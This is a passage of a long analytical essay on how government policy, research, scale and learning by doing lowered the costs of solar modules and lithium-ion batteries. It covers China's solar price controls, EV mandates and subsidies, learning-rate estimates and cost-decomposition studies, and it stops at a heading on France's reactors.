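In 2025 China's leaders began a campaign against "involution", their term for competition that leaves everyone worse off. Six ministries called solar executives to a meeting that August and promised action against sales below cost. Manufacturers agreed to limit production, and the price of polysilicon rose above 50,000 yuan per tonne, according to PV Tech's *China's six ministries hold PV symposium*.

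The polysilicon makers then planned to spend about $7 billion on closing surplus capacity. pv magazine reported that the market regulator stopped them in January 2026. According to Trivium China (2026), a research firm, the regulator objected to companies sharing their production costs and intended prices, and threatened antitrust action. The government wanted higher prices, but the industry's most direct way to raise them was to form a cartel.

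In April the government stopped refunding value-added tax on solar exports, which removed a subsidy for foreign buyers. By summer prices were falling again, so regulators tried to define "below cost". Companies had used different accounting methods, which made the ban on selling below cost hard to enforce. A voluntary standard released on 27 July gave the industry a common way to calculate the cost of polysilicon, wafers, cells and modules. On 31 July the regulator told manufacturers to check their prices but set no minimum, according to pv magazine's *China draws a line under the solar price war* (2026). Polysilicon futures rose 9% on the next trading day to 35,890 yuan per tonne, still well below the price a year earlier.

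Eight polysilicon producers promised on 6 August not to sell below the cost given by the new standard, as TaiyangNews' *Eight Chinese Polysilicon Makers Agree To Fair Pricing* (2026) reported. In September, regulators tightened limits on energy use to push out inefficient producers. Caixin's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) noted that polysilicon was still selling below its average production cost.

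The effect on module prices has been very small. SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) put modules for large Chinese plants at about 0.71 yuan per watt in late August and just under 0.70 yuan by mid-October, close to most firms' cash costs. Stocks were high and factories were still overproducing. A minimum efficiency standard that takes effect in January 2027 pushed prices down further in the short run, because manufacturers discounted modules that would soon be hard to sell. On 17 November the benchmark export price was $0.106 per watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026).

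Polysilicon producers cut output in October, and pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026) reported that the industry expected deeper cuts over the winter. Buyers seemed to doubt that the cuts would raise module prices. pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reported a price of $0.105 per watt for export modules to be delivered in the last three quarters of 2027, slightly less than for immediate delivery.

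## Electric vehicle mandates and subsidies, and the cost of batteries

The claim that policy made clean technology cheap is harder to support for lithium-ion batteries than for solar, because most of the fall in battery prices came before many people bought electric cars. Our World in Data puts the price of a cell at $7,500 per kWh in 1991, when Sony began selling them, and $181 in 2018, both in 2018 dollars. The price halved between 2014 and 2018, so it must have been around $360 in 2014, when electric cars made up less than 1% of new cars worldwide. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the fall between 1991 and 2018 had happened by 2014. The share is a little under two-thirds if the comparison runs to 2024, when cells cost $78 according to bne IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026).

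The early customers, makers of camcorders, phones and laptops, needed no subsidy. At $1,000 per kWh, the cells for a 50 watt-hour laptop battery cost $50, a reasonable price for a lighter computer. The cells for a 60 kWh car would have cost $60,000. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, used nearly 7,000 cells of a standard laptop size. Car policy therefore can't have started the decline in battery prices, although it may have kept it going or sped it up.

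### How a mandate differs from a subsidy

A vehicle mandate requires carmakers to sell a minimum share of electric cars or to keep the average emissions of their new cars below a limit. Under many mandates, carmakers earn credits by selling electric cars, and those with too few credits can buy more from those with a surplus.

Suppose carmakers A and B each sell 100,000 cars a year, and the government requires one credit for every ten cars sold. Each electric car earns one credit. A loses $4,000 on each electric car it sells in place of a petrol one, and B loses $10,000. If they comply separately, A loses $40 million and B loses $100 million. If A instead makes all 20,000 electric cars and sells half the credits to B for $6,000 each, the total loss falls from $140 million to $80 million. A earns $60 million from credits that cost it $40 million, and B saves $40 million.

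At a credit price of $6,000, each petrol car costs its maker an extra $600 because it adds a tenth of a credit to what the company owes. An electric car earns one credit and uses up a tenth, so it brings in $5,400. The mandate works like a tax on petrol cars that funds a subsidy for electric ones, so the cost falls on petrol car buyers and carmakers' shareholders. Purchase subsidies are instead funded by taxpayers, and carmakers can keep some of the money by raising their prices. *Pass-through of Electric Vehicle Subsidies* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) found that buyers received 70% to 80% of the subsidy on average.

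Under a mandate, the price of credits falls as batteries get cheaper and reaches zero once electric cars are as profitable as petrol ones. A fixed subsidy falls only when the government cuts it, which is how Germany and Spain lost control of what they spent on solar. But a mandate stops adding demand once carmakers can meet it easily, so regulators have to keep raising the target.

In theory, a mandate also gives battery makers a more predictable market, because it sets the number of electric cars and lets their price vary. The market is only more predictable if the regulator keeps to its schedule when carmakers complain about the cost.

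### California's mandate

California repeatedly relaxed its mandate for zero-emission cars. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered in the state zero-emission by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. General Motors began leasing its EV1, which ran on lead-acid batteries, in 1996. That year the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003 because it thought batteries weren't ready. It later gave partial credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars. After some carmakers sued, it let companies meet part of the requirement with a small number of fuel-cell cars. General Motors took back its EV1s and crushed most of them.

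In the late 1990s Nissan built a lithium-ion car for California, the Altra, but made only about 200, far too few to affect the price of cells.

The mandate mattered more once a company wanted to sell electric cars. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, in early 2013, helped by $68 million from selling credits to other carmakers. By then California had set targets that rose to 22% in 2025. Because a long-range car could earn several credits, carmakers could meet that target with electric cars making up only about 8% of their sales. In 2022 the board adopted a new schedule that reached 100% in 2035.

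### American loans and tax credits

The US federal government lent carmakers about $8 billion from 2009 under a programme for efficient vehicles, including $5.9 billion to Ford and $465 million to Tesla. Tesla repaid its loan early, but Fisker, another electric car company, failed and cost taxpayers about $139 million. A123, a battery maker with a $249 million federal grant, went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese company bought it.

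American buyers could also claim a tax credit of up to $7,500. The credit rose with battery capacity only up to about 16 kWh, so it gave carmakers no reason to fit the much larger batteries that most electric cars now use. The credit also shrank once a carmaker had sold 200,000 eligible cars, which penalized the companies that had done the most to build the market.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 removed that limit but required some of the battery's minerals and components to come from approved countries. It also paid manufacturers $35 for each kWh of cells made in the United States, nearly half the 2026 world average cell price. *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that local-content rules quadruple the expansion of American cell factories. But the rules also raise costs, and undo more than half of the extra electric car adoption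 that buyer subsidies alone would produce.

### China's subsidies, approved suppliers and dual credits

China subsidized private buyers of electric cars from 2010 to 2022, with payments that depended on driving range. Between January 2016 and June 2019, it subsidized only cars with batteries from suppliers on an approved list, all of them Chinese. Korean and Japanese firms that had built factories in China lost most of their market there.

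As the government reduced the subsidies, it introduced a dual-credit rule that moved the cost to carmakers. One set of credits covers the average fuel consumption of a company's cars, and the other covers electric cars and plug-in hybrids. A company can use surplus electric credits to make up for petrol cars that use too much fuel, but not the reverse. The electric target started at 10% in 2019 and rose to 38% in 2025. Like California's, it was less demanding than it looked, because a long-range car could earn five credits at first. A company could therefore meet the 2019 target with electric cars making up about 2% of its sales.

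### Europe's emissions limits

The European Union (EU) limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. From 2015 the limit was 130 grams per kilometre, which carmakers met mainly with more efficient engines and diesels. The 95-gram limit that followed in 2020 was much harder to meet without electric cars. A carmaker that exceeds its target pays €95 per excess gram for every new car it registers that year.

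A company above its limit saves 120 × €95 = €11,400 in penalties by replacing one car that emits 120 grams with an electric car. Few governments have offered a purchase subsidy that large. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose from 3% of new cars in the EU in 2019 to more than 10% in 2020. Germany and France also raised their purchase subsidies in 2020, so the increase was not due to the limit alone.

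The EU tightened its limits in large steps, so demand grew in bursts. The battery-electric share of new car sales fell in 2024, when carmakers had little reason to sell more of them, and rose again when a stricter limit took effect in 2025.

### Why estimates of the learning rate differ

Published learning rates for lithium-ion cells range from 14% to 30%. Extending the price trends behind them puts the date when cells reach $75 per kWh between 2009 and 2027. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) collected 90 data series to find out why the estimates differ. They combined the most reliable series and fitted Wright's law to the data from 1992 to 2016.

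| Price | Measure of production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, per kWh | Energy capacity | 18.9% |
| All cells, per kWh | Number of cells | 20.4% |
| Cylindrical cells, per kWh | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |
| All cells, adjusted for energy density | Number of cells | 26.6% |
| Cylindrical cells, adjusted for energy density | Number of cylindrical cells | 30.9% |

In the last two rows, smaller batteries count as progress. Between 1991 and 2018, the energy density of the best cells rose from about 200 watt-hours per litre to more than 700. Ziegler and Trancik divided the price per kWh by energy density, so a cell that costs half as much per kWh and takes up half the space counts as four times better. That is reasonable for a phone battery, but it greatly overstates progress for a grid battery, where size matters much less. They concluded that manufacturers' focus on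 compact cells may have slowed the fall in price, and that batteries designed for the grid could get cheaper faster.

The learning rate also varied widely depending on the years chosen, even among periods of seven years or more within a single set of price and production figures.

These are all correlations, with the problems that Sahal and Nordhaus described. Ziegler and Trancik found that cumulative patents fitted prices better than cumulative production did, with prices falling 40% for each doubling of patents. Their data can't show how much an extra order for car batteries lowers costs.

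### Learning by doing in car batteries

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, tried to measure that effect. Battery contracts are secret, so they worked backwards from the price of each electric car:

battery cost = car price − carmaker's margin − battery supplier's margin − cost of the rest of the car

The researchers used sales data from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which together bought about 95% of the world's electric cars, and identified the battery supplier for each model. They estimated carmakers' margins from how sensitive buyers were to price, and battery suppliers' margins from a model of bargaining. The cost of the rest of the car depended on features such as its size and power.

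Efficient battery suppliers may win more orders, as productive aircraft plants did during the war. To avoid this problem, the economists used differences in experience that came from government policy. A supplier whose batteries happened to go into heavily subsidized models sold more for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. If firms learn to cut costs by producing more, that supplier's costs should have fallen faster.

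In the January 2025 draft by Barwick and colleagues, the learning rate was 13% before they controlled for technical progress, factory size, materials and carmakers' own experience, and 7.5% afterwards. The current version gives 9.2%, less than half of Ziegler and Trancik's 20.4%. Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the newer results, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to learning by doing, 34% to industry-wide technical progress, and the rest to materials, chemistry and economies of scale.

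This is better evidence than a fitted curve, but the split between learning and technical progress is uncertain because the economists couldn't separate industry-wide learning from the passage of time. Some of the "technical progress" may therefore be due to production. Subsidies may also encourage research. *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that a 10% increase in the incentives a firm received was associated with about 4% more electric vehicle innovation. The measure of experience also leaves out cells for electronics, which Panasonic, LG and Samsung had made for years. Counting them would mean fewer doublings of experience and probably a higher learning rate.

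### What the purchase subsidies achieved

Barwick and colleagues then simulated the market with and without subsidies and learning. Subsidies alone raised electric car sales by 0.83 million over the eight years, and learning alone raised them by 2.83 million. Together they raised sales by 6.06 million, more than the sum of the two separate effects, because subsidized sales made batteries cheaper and cheaper batteries led to more sales.

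These figures imply total sales of about 5.8 million with learning but no subsidies, and 9.0 million with both, so the subsidies added about 0.64 of a doubling. That lowers battery costs by about 6% at a learning rate of 9.2%, and by about 14% at 20.4%. This crude estimate uses industry totals and is probably too low, because some suppliers started with almost no experience and owed most of their early orders to subsidies. It also leaves out the effects of mandates and larger factories. Even so, it suggests that purchase subsidies caused only a modest part of the fall in battery costs, which exceeded 80% between 2010 and 2020.

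The subsidies could still be worth the money. In the January 2025 draft, $13.1 billion of American subsidies produced worldwide gains of $16.5 billion for buyers and firms, after subtracting the subsidies' cost. China's $22.3 billion produced gains of $32.3 billion, and Europe's $16.4 billion produced gains of $11.6 billion. Some of the gain comes from offsetting the high margins that discourage people from buying electric cars, rather than from learning.

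### The effect of the approved-supplier list

Barwick and colleagues estimate that leading Chinese suppliers' batteries cost about $750 per kWh to make in 2014, compared with $650 for Korean suppliers and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese firms caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020. The approved-supplier list contributed to this by raising Chinese suppliers' sales by 24% between 2016 and 2020, while foreign suppliers' sales fell by 14%.

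The January draft estimates that Chinese battery firms gained $3.2 billion in profit from the list and Chinese consumers lost $0.8 billion through higher prices. According to Stanford SCCEI, the newer version estimates the loss to other countries at $7.6 billion. Carmakers in China lost money in the first two years, when some had to switch to more expensive local batteries, and gained later as those batteries became cheaper.

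The list worked partly because of its timing. The leading Chinese firms had little experience, so they learned a lot from each additional order. In the simulations, the same policy would have made China worse off if it had run from 2021 to 2024. Countries now copying it could also end up worse off, although a newcomer such as the United States may have more to learn than China did by 2021.

### Cheaper chemistry, spare factories and metals

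Battery prices also depend on what the cells are made of. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells contain no nickel or cobalt, so they are cheaper than nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells, but they store less energy per kilogram. In 2025 LFP packs cost an average of $81 per kWh and NMC packs $128, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Les batteries au lithium n'ont jamais été aussi peu chères*.

Cheeseman (2025), in *EVs4ALL Program Update*, puts LFP's share of the electric vehicle market at 25% in 2021 and 45% in 2025, with NMC making up the rest. At 2025 prices, that switch alone would reduce the average battery price by about 8%. Chinese policy had delayed the switch, because from 2017 the government paid larger subsidies for batteries with more energy per kilogram, which favoured NMC. LFP recovered only as the subsidies shrank and manufacturers found ways to pack its cells more tightly.

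LFP also made batteries less sensitive to metal prices. Expensive metals pushed up battery prices in 2022. The price of cobalt rose by 124% between January and October 2025 after the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports, as electrive's *Bloomberg-Studie* (2025) reports, but battery prices still fell. McKerracher credits LFP, long-term contracts and hedging.

The other reason was overcapacity. Chinese factories could make 557 gigawatt-hours of cells a year for stationary storage, more than double what the world was expected to install in 2025. The average price of a stationary pack fell by 45% that year, to $70 per kWh. Such a steep fall reflects competition for orders more than learning, though McKerracher argues that lower margins can't explain the whole decline in battery prices.

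### Prices by region and use

The table gives BloombergNEF's average pack prices, as reported by McKerracher, Energy-Storage.news and Kothari. The changes use BloombergNEF's restated 2025 prices.

| Market | 2025 ($ per kWh) | 2026 ($ per kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 84 | 88 | +2% |
| North America | about 121 | 145 | +16% |
| Europe | about 131 | 130 | −4% |
| Battery-electric cars | 99 | 104 | +2% |
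| Stationary storage | 70 | 89 | +23% |

North American buyers paid about 65% more than Chinese buyers in 2026. Tariffs and a move towards local production raised American prices, while European buyers benefited from Chinese exports and more competition.

### From cars to the grid

Grid storage became cheap largely because of electric cars. A decade ago, the storage market was too small to pay for new lithium mines, refineries and giant cell factories. Car buyers, helped by subsidies and mandates, provided enough demand to pay for them, and storage companies could then buy similar cells from the same suppliers. Storage also benefited from LFP cells, whose extra weight matters little in a stationary battery. The cost of power from a four-hour grid battery fell from $107 to $78 per MWh during 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in The Straits Times' *Batteries come into focus in this electricity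 and energy roller-coaster*.

By 2026 demand for storage was in turn affecting car batteries. Some LFP cells became scarce in China. Kothari reports that in the United States, LG, SK On, General Motors and Tesla cut car battery output and moved towards storage. BloombergNEF had predicted that the average pack price would fall 3% in 2026.

### Governments withdraw support

The United States ended its tax credits for electric car buyers after September 2025. Congress had also revoked the federal permission behind California's 2035 schedule, and California and other states sued, so carmakers couldn't tell which targets would apply. The EU let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, which spared them an immediate penalty. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed lowering the emissions cut required in 2035 from 100% to 90%. China restored half of its purchase tax on electric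 cars in January 2026.

Alan Jenn, a researcher interviewed in *EV batteries get cheaper despite headwinds* (Lee, 2025), expected batteries to keep getting cheaper without American support. This is plausible because the United States is a small part of the world market and most of the cost reduction now happens in China. But foreign buyers may see less of any saving, because China plans to remove its remaining tax rebate on battery exports in January 2027 and raise its consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries later that year (DonanımHaber, *Küresel batarya fiyatları 2026'da yükseldi*).

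## Demand-pull and technology-push: what each contributed

Feed-in tariffs, vehicle mandates and purchase subsidies are demand-pull policies, which enlarge the market for a technology. Technology-push policies lower the cost of inventing or improving a technology, mainly through research funding. A government with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on each, so it matters which of them made solar panels and batteries cheap.

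The effects of demand-pull and technology-push are hard to separate because sales pay for research. If a manufacturer spends 5% of its revenue on research and a feed-in tariff raises its sales from $1 billion to $2 billion a year, its research budget grows from $50 million to $100 million without any government grant. Research can also create demand by making a product good enough to sell.

How much research the extra sales pay for depends on the industry. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 200 papers, reports that research spending is 10% to 15% of turnover in information technology and pharmaceuticals but less than 1% in energy supply. A new drug can earn huge profits because it does something no other drug does, while a solar plant sells the same electricity as a coal plant.

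### The economic case for using both

The usual argument for combining push and pull is that they address two separate market failures. Companies that burn coal don't pay for the damage their pollution does, so they have too little reason to switch to solar panels. A company that finds a cheaper way to make panels can't keep all of the benefit because its rivals will copy it, so companies do too little research.

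Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would save the solar industry $30 million, but the company that does the work would keep only $6 million of that, so it won't go ahead. If a carbon tax doubled the demand for panels, the company's share would rise to $12 million and it would do the project. Demand-pull policy can therefore lead to more research. A grant of just over $4 million would also have been enough to get this project done, but unlike the tax, it wouldn't give anyone a reason to burn less coal in the meantime.

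In 2008 Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell compared six policies for cutting carbon dioxide in a model of the American electricity industry. A price on emissions was the cheapest single policy, a subsidy for renewable power came fifth and a research subsidy came last. A combination of policies was much cheaper than any one of them, because it could deal with pollution, research and learning by doing separately. Research ranked low because the goal was to reach a given cut in emissions, so the result doesn't mean that research is a poor way to make solar panels cheaper.

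In 2012, Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued that subsidies for clean research can be temporary if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes. In their model, researchers prefer to work on dirty technology because it has a bigger market and more past inventions to build on, which keeps it ahead. A carbon tax and a research subsidy can redirect them to clean technology, and once it has caught up, they choose it without help. A carbon tax alone could also redirect them, but it would have to be much higher. A 2016 study by Aghion and others, cited by Grubb and colleagues, provides some evidence for the model's central assumption. It found that carmakers with a history of clean patents were much more likely to respond to higher fuel prices with further clean patents.

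### The Block Buy and Japan's rooftops

The American government used both kinds of policy after the 1973 oil crisis. It gave research grants and bought solar modules in a series of orders known as the Block Buy. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, set stricter requirements for each block, tested the modules and showed manufacturers why modules had failed. The first three blocks came to less than half a megawatt, so the testing may have mattered more than the revenue.

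Solar module costs fell fivefold between 1974 and 1981, according to an article in Science|Business that draws on the work of Gregory Nemet, an energy policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They didn't fall that quickly again until after 2010. Part of the early fall came from a shift to panels for use on the ground, which didn't have to be as good as panels for satellites.

The Reagan administration considered commercial development a job for private companies. It cut the federal solar programme by 90% in the three years after 1981, and the Block Buy ended in 1985. European governments didn't make up for the cuts. Wolfgang Palz, who ran the European Commission's solar research, argued in 1983 for at least 500 million ECUs (the euro's predecessor) to subsidize buyers and 400 million to 750 million ECUs for new factories. The Commission continued to spend only tens of millions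 a year, and that money went to research.

Science|Business reports that module prices fell by 79% in the two decades from 1981, while installed capacity grew more than 100-fold. In the next two decades, prices fell by 96% and capacity grew more than 600-fold. Prices fell by about 7.5% a year in the first period and 15% a year in the second, when capacity was growing faster. Wright's law predicts this pattern, which counts against Moore's law. But the United States had cut its research and its purchases together, so we can't tell from the years of slower decline whether research or purchases mattered more.

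Japan kept its research programme going through the 1980s. Its manufacturers also had niche markets, where customers paid a high price because the alternatives were worse. A calculator needed only a tiny cell, and even expensive panels could be cheaper than diesel deliveries for a remote radio mast. These sales gave manufacturers experience at no cost to the taxpayer.

In 1994 the Japanese government began paying half the cost of household rooftop solar systems. By 2000 Japan was installing more than 15,000 systems a year. The government reduced the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005. In a 2019 presentation, Nemet listed niche markets among the reasons solar became cheap, along with scientific understanding, knowledge spillovers and robust policy support.

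### Splitting up the fall in module costs

Engineers can try to work out what made a product cheaper by looking at how manufacturers make it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for silicon modules in 1980, 2001 and 2012. Their cost equation is, in simplified form,

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × yield)

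Yield is the share of output that isn't faulty. Factory costs include labour, electricity and machinery. Doubling a plant's size lowers these costs by about 17% per module.

The difficulty is that many things improved at once. Suppose a module costs $1.00 per watt, and its materials account for the whole cost. Halving the price of the materials would save 50 cents, and so would doubling the module's efficiency. Doing both lowers the cost to 25 cents, a saving of 75 cents, although the separate savings add up to $1.00. Kavlak and colleagues solve this with logarithms. If a variable multiplies part of the cost by a factor *f*, its contribution is

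*C̃* × ln *f*, where *C̃* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) ÷ (ln *C*₂ − ln *C*₁)

and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are that part of the cost at the start and end. In the example, *C̃* is 54 cents and each improvement gets credit for 37.5 cents, so the contributions add up correctly.

Between 1980 and 2001, the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $4.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. The values of *C̃* for silicon, other materials and factory costs add up to about $12.30 per watt. Module efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, which multiplied all three costs by 8/13. The natural logarithm of 8/13 is −0.49, and multiplying it by $12.30 shows that better efficiency saved about $6 per watt, or 24% of the total fall.

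Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each improvement to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine production.

| Source of saving | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
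| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | Chipmakers until 2001, then scale |
| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | Not assigned |

These add up to 61% for research, 19% for scale and 7% for learning by doing in the first period. In the second, research falls to 43%, scale rises to 46% and learning by doing stays at 7%. Kavlak and colleagues describe scale as "approaching" research after 2001, but it is slightly ahead in their own figures. Scale's larger share is unsurprising, since the typical plant grew from 13 megawatts a year in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012.

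From 1980 to 2012, they attribute 59% of the fall in cost to research and 22% to scale. Those shares mostly reflect the years before 2001, when 89% of the fall in dollars took place. Weighting each period by its percentage fall instead gives research about 54% and scale about 30%.

The results also depend heavily on the cost equation. Nemet's 2006 study used a similar method for 1980 to 2001, and the Breakthrough Institute's *How Solar Panels Became Cheap* describes it as an attack on simple experience curves. By Kavlak and colleagues' reckoning, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in costs to larger plants, while they attributed 8%. He assumed that larger plants lower all costs, while they assumed that plant size affects only factory costs. He also left out materials other than silicon. The two studies agree that learning by doing, in the narrow sense of routine improvement, contributed little.

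Green (2019) objected in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that this kind of accounting overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar would probably still be expensive. For example, Martin Green's laboratory in Australia trained the founder of Suntech. Researchers can use a cost equation to measure the effect of large Chinese factories, but not to explain why anyone built them.

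### Batteries

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to cylindrical cells of the size used in laptops. The estimated cost of a typical cell fell from about $810 per kWh in 1995–2000 to about $210 per kWh in 2010–2015.

Almost half of the fall came from getting more usable energy out of a cell of the same size. For example, the metal can and safety parts cost 56 cents per cell in the late 1990s, or about $106 per kWh. By the early 2010s each cell stored about twice as much energy, so the same parts at the same price would have cost $51 per kWh. Higher charge density alone accounted for 38% of the overall fall, and cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) for another 18%. Larger plants and other savings in factory costs contributed 14%, with a plausible range of 1% to 26%.

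Ziegler and colleagues attribute 54% of the fall in lithium-ion battery costs to research, 30% to scale, 2% to learning by doing and the rest to other causes such as metal prices. More than 90% of the research contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Ziegler points out in MIT's *Reasons behind lithium ion batteries rapid cost decline* that research remained the largest contributor long after the batteries went on sale. Some analysts had expected research to matter less by then.

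The data for the 1990s are thin. The average price from 1995 to 2000 was $2,140 per kWh, far above the estimated cost of $810. Ziegler and colleagues think the gap is partly because most of their cost data came from close to 2000, when the price was about $990. The study also ends before electric cars became the main market, and it leaves out the cheaper LFP cells that many of those cars now use.

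### What the breakdowns can't show about policy

Companies pay for much of the research out of sales, so demand-pull as well as technology-push contributes to the savings from research. Kavlak and colleagues therefore credit policies that enlarged the market with all of the savings from scale and learning by doing, plus half of the savings from research. They chose half because public and private research spending had been of similar size. By this method, those policies account for about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012.

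That figure depends heavily on the assumption about private research. The share would be 29% if private research achieved nothing and 88% if it achieved everything. The calculation also assumes that policy created the whole market, although the makers of calculators and radio masts bought solar cells without a subsidy. This assumption would be plainly wrong for batteries, since most early customers bought phones and laptops. Ziegler and colleagues don't estimate a share for policy.

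A larger problem is that we can't use a breakdown to predict what would have happened without one of the causes. Nobody would have built a 1,000-megawatt factory for the modules of 1980, which turned only 8% of sunlight into electricity and cost $29 per watt. A better cell design also saves very little money if nobody builds a factory to make it. When two causes depend on each other, removing either one could prevent far more of the fall in costs than the breakdown attributes to it.

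Ziegler and colleagues' figure of 2% for learning by doing is not evidence that demand did little, because their breakdown can count savings from research funded by sales under research instead. Barwick and colleagues attribute 42% of the fall in car battery costs to learning by doing. The two studies cover different years, but they also measure different things. Barwick and colleagues measured how costs fell as each supplier produced more, whatever the reason. If a battery company used its profits to develop a better cathode, the saving could count as learning by doing in their study and as research in Ziegler and colleagues' breakdown.

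### What patents show

Economists usually compare policies across countries by counting patents, because patent data cover many years and technologies. In a 2010 study, Nick Johnstone, Ivan Haščič and David Popp used this method for renewable energy in 25 rich countries between 1978 and 2003. They found that the best policy depended on how expensive the technology was. General obligations to buy renewable power raised patenting in wind, which was already close to competitive. Solar needed a targeted subsidy, such as a feed-in tariff, because companies would meet a general obligation with cheaper renewables. Public research spending also raised patenting.

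In 2012 Michael Peters and colleagues compared the effects of domestic and foreign policies on solar patenting in 15 countries from 1978 to 2005. Research funding raised patenting only in the country that paid for it. Policies that created demand raised patenting both at home and abroad, which makes sense because manufacturers can export to subsidized markets.

In a 2014 working paper on patents in several renewable technologies, Christoph Böhringer, Dietmar Harhoff and colleagues found no clear evidence that Germany's feed-in tariff had increased innovation. A government advisory commission chaired by Harhoff used this finding to argue for abolishing the tariff. One possible explanation for the finding is that the tariff paid for each kilowatt-hour from an approved type of plant, so a company could earn plenty by selling an existing design.

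If German demand also led companies in Japan and China to innovate, as Peters and colleagues' results suggest, a study of Germany alone would miss much of the effect. The German result is therefore less contradictory than it looks. But innovation abroad does little to fulfil a German government's promise to its voters of innovation at home.

Grubb and colleagues found that higher energy prices, carbon prices and targeted support for renewables generally increase patenting, though the size of the effect varies widely. Among the solar studies they cite, Kruse and Wetzel estimated that a 1% rise in energy prices increases patenting by 1.12%, Vincenzi and Ozabaci put the increase at about 0.1%, and a study of China by He and colleagues found a 0.8% fall. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that Europe's emissions trading system raised climate-related patents by about 9% at the companies it covered,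 without reducing their other patents. Interviews with such companies suggest that they mostly worked on efficiency and carbon capture rather than renewables.

Patent counts are also a poor measure of cost reductions. In another study in the review, Kim and colleagues found that carbon prices had no significant effect on wind and solar patents across 16 countries but did lower the cost of installed systems. A small change on the production line may save a lot of money without anyone patenting it.

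Grubb and colleagues go further and conclude that the link between production and cost exists mostly because more production lowers costs. This is probably too confident. An article in RenewEconomy by one of the review's co-authors acknowledges that few studies explicitly test the direction of causation, although those that do find a strong role for production. The review also left out studies that looked only at public research, so it can't show whether a dollar of demand-pull achieves more than a dollar of technology-push. The patent studies don't settle that either, but they support the weaker claim that each kind of policy produces some innovation that would not have happened otherwise.

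### Does fast growth favour old designs?

A company whose product is selling well may build another factory rather than develop a replacement. Rival designs then fall further behind, because the established one gets cheaper as more of it is sold. Demand-pull policy could therefore leave the world with the established design even if a rival would eventually have been better.

Nemet found some support for this in a 2009 study of wind power in California, where tax credits and generous contracts created a large market in the early 1980s. Applications for the most important wind patents, measured by later citations, fell just as demand rose sharply. The industry had quickly settled on one basic design, which left less room for a radically different turbine. But federal research funding was also falling, and investors doubted that the subsidies would last, so the study doesn't show that fast growth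 caused the decline. In later work, Nemet found that the knowledge companies gained from experience faded quickly and that they learned less from each additional unit. The Breakthrough Institute quotes his conclusion that governments should consider paying companies to record and share what they learn.

In a 2013 study, Joern Hoppmann and colleagues examined the same worry in solar through case studies of nine manufacturers and interviews with 16 industry experts. Subsidized growth gave companies more money for research, and most increased their research. But makers of established silicon panels shifted their effort towards expanding production. Companies with newer designs had much less to gain from expansion, so the boom made it harder for them to enter the market. Nine companies are too few to show how common these effects were.

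The main rivals to silicon panels were thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of another semiconductor. Grubb and colleagues report Hoppmann's finding that the polysilicon shortage directed research towards thin film. It reached about a sixth of world production in 2009, then shrank to a few percent after polysilicon became cheap. This looks like lock-in, but silicon may have been the better technology. Silicon manufacturers have also replaced their standard cell design twice since then, during the fastest growth in the industry's history, and each new design used much of the existing equipment.

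Batteries followed a similar pattern. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could introduce new cathode materials fairly easily because the rest of the cell and the factory stayed much the same. Rapid growth seems compatible with this kind of new design. The danger is greater for a technology that needs its own factories and can't yet compete anywhere. Nemet compared policies for organic solar cells, an early-stage alternative to silicon, and found that research funding was more likely than purchase subsidies to bring them to market. Ziegler and colleagues want governments to keep funding research into other battery chemistries because lithium-ion may become so cheap that private investors won't fund rivals.

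## Technologies that stayed expensive despite support

Some energy technologies have had at least as much public support as solar panels without becoming cheap. In a few cases, unit cost rose as cumulative production grew, which economists call negative learning. At a learning rate of −10%, unit cost rises by about 10% with each doubling of cumulative production. With slow learning, the cost still falls, but by so little per doubling that the learning investment may never pay off.

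A programme that pays for only two or three plants can't show whether costs fall with experience. At a 20% learning rate, the third plant should cost 30% less than the first, but a difficult site or a rise in wages can easily cancel out that saving on a large construction project.

### France's 58 reactors

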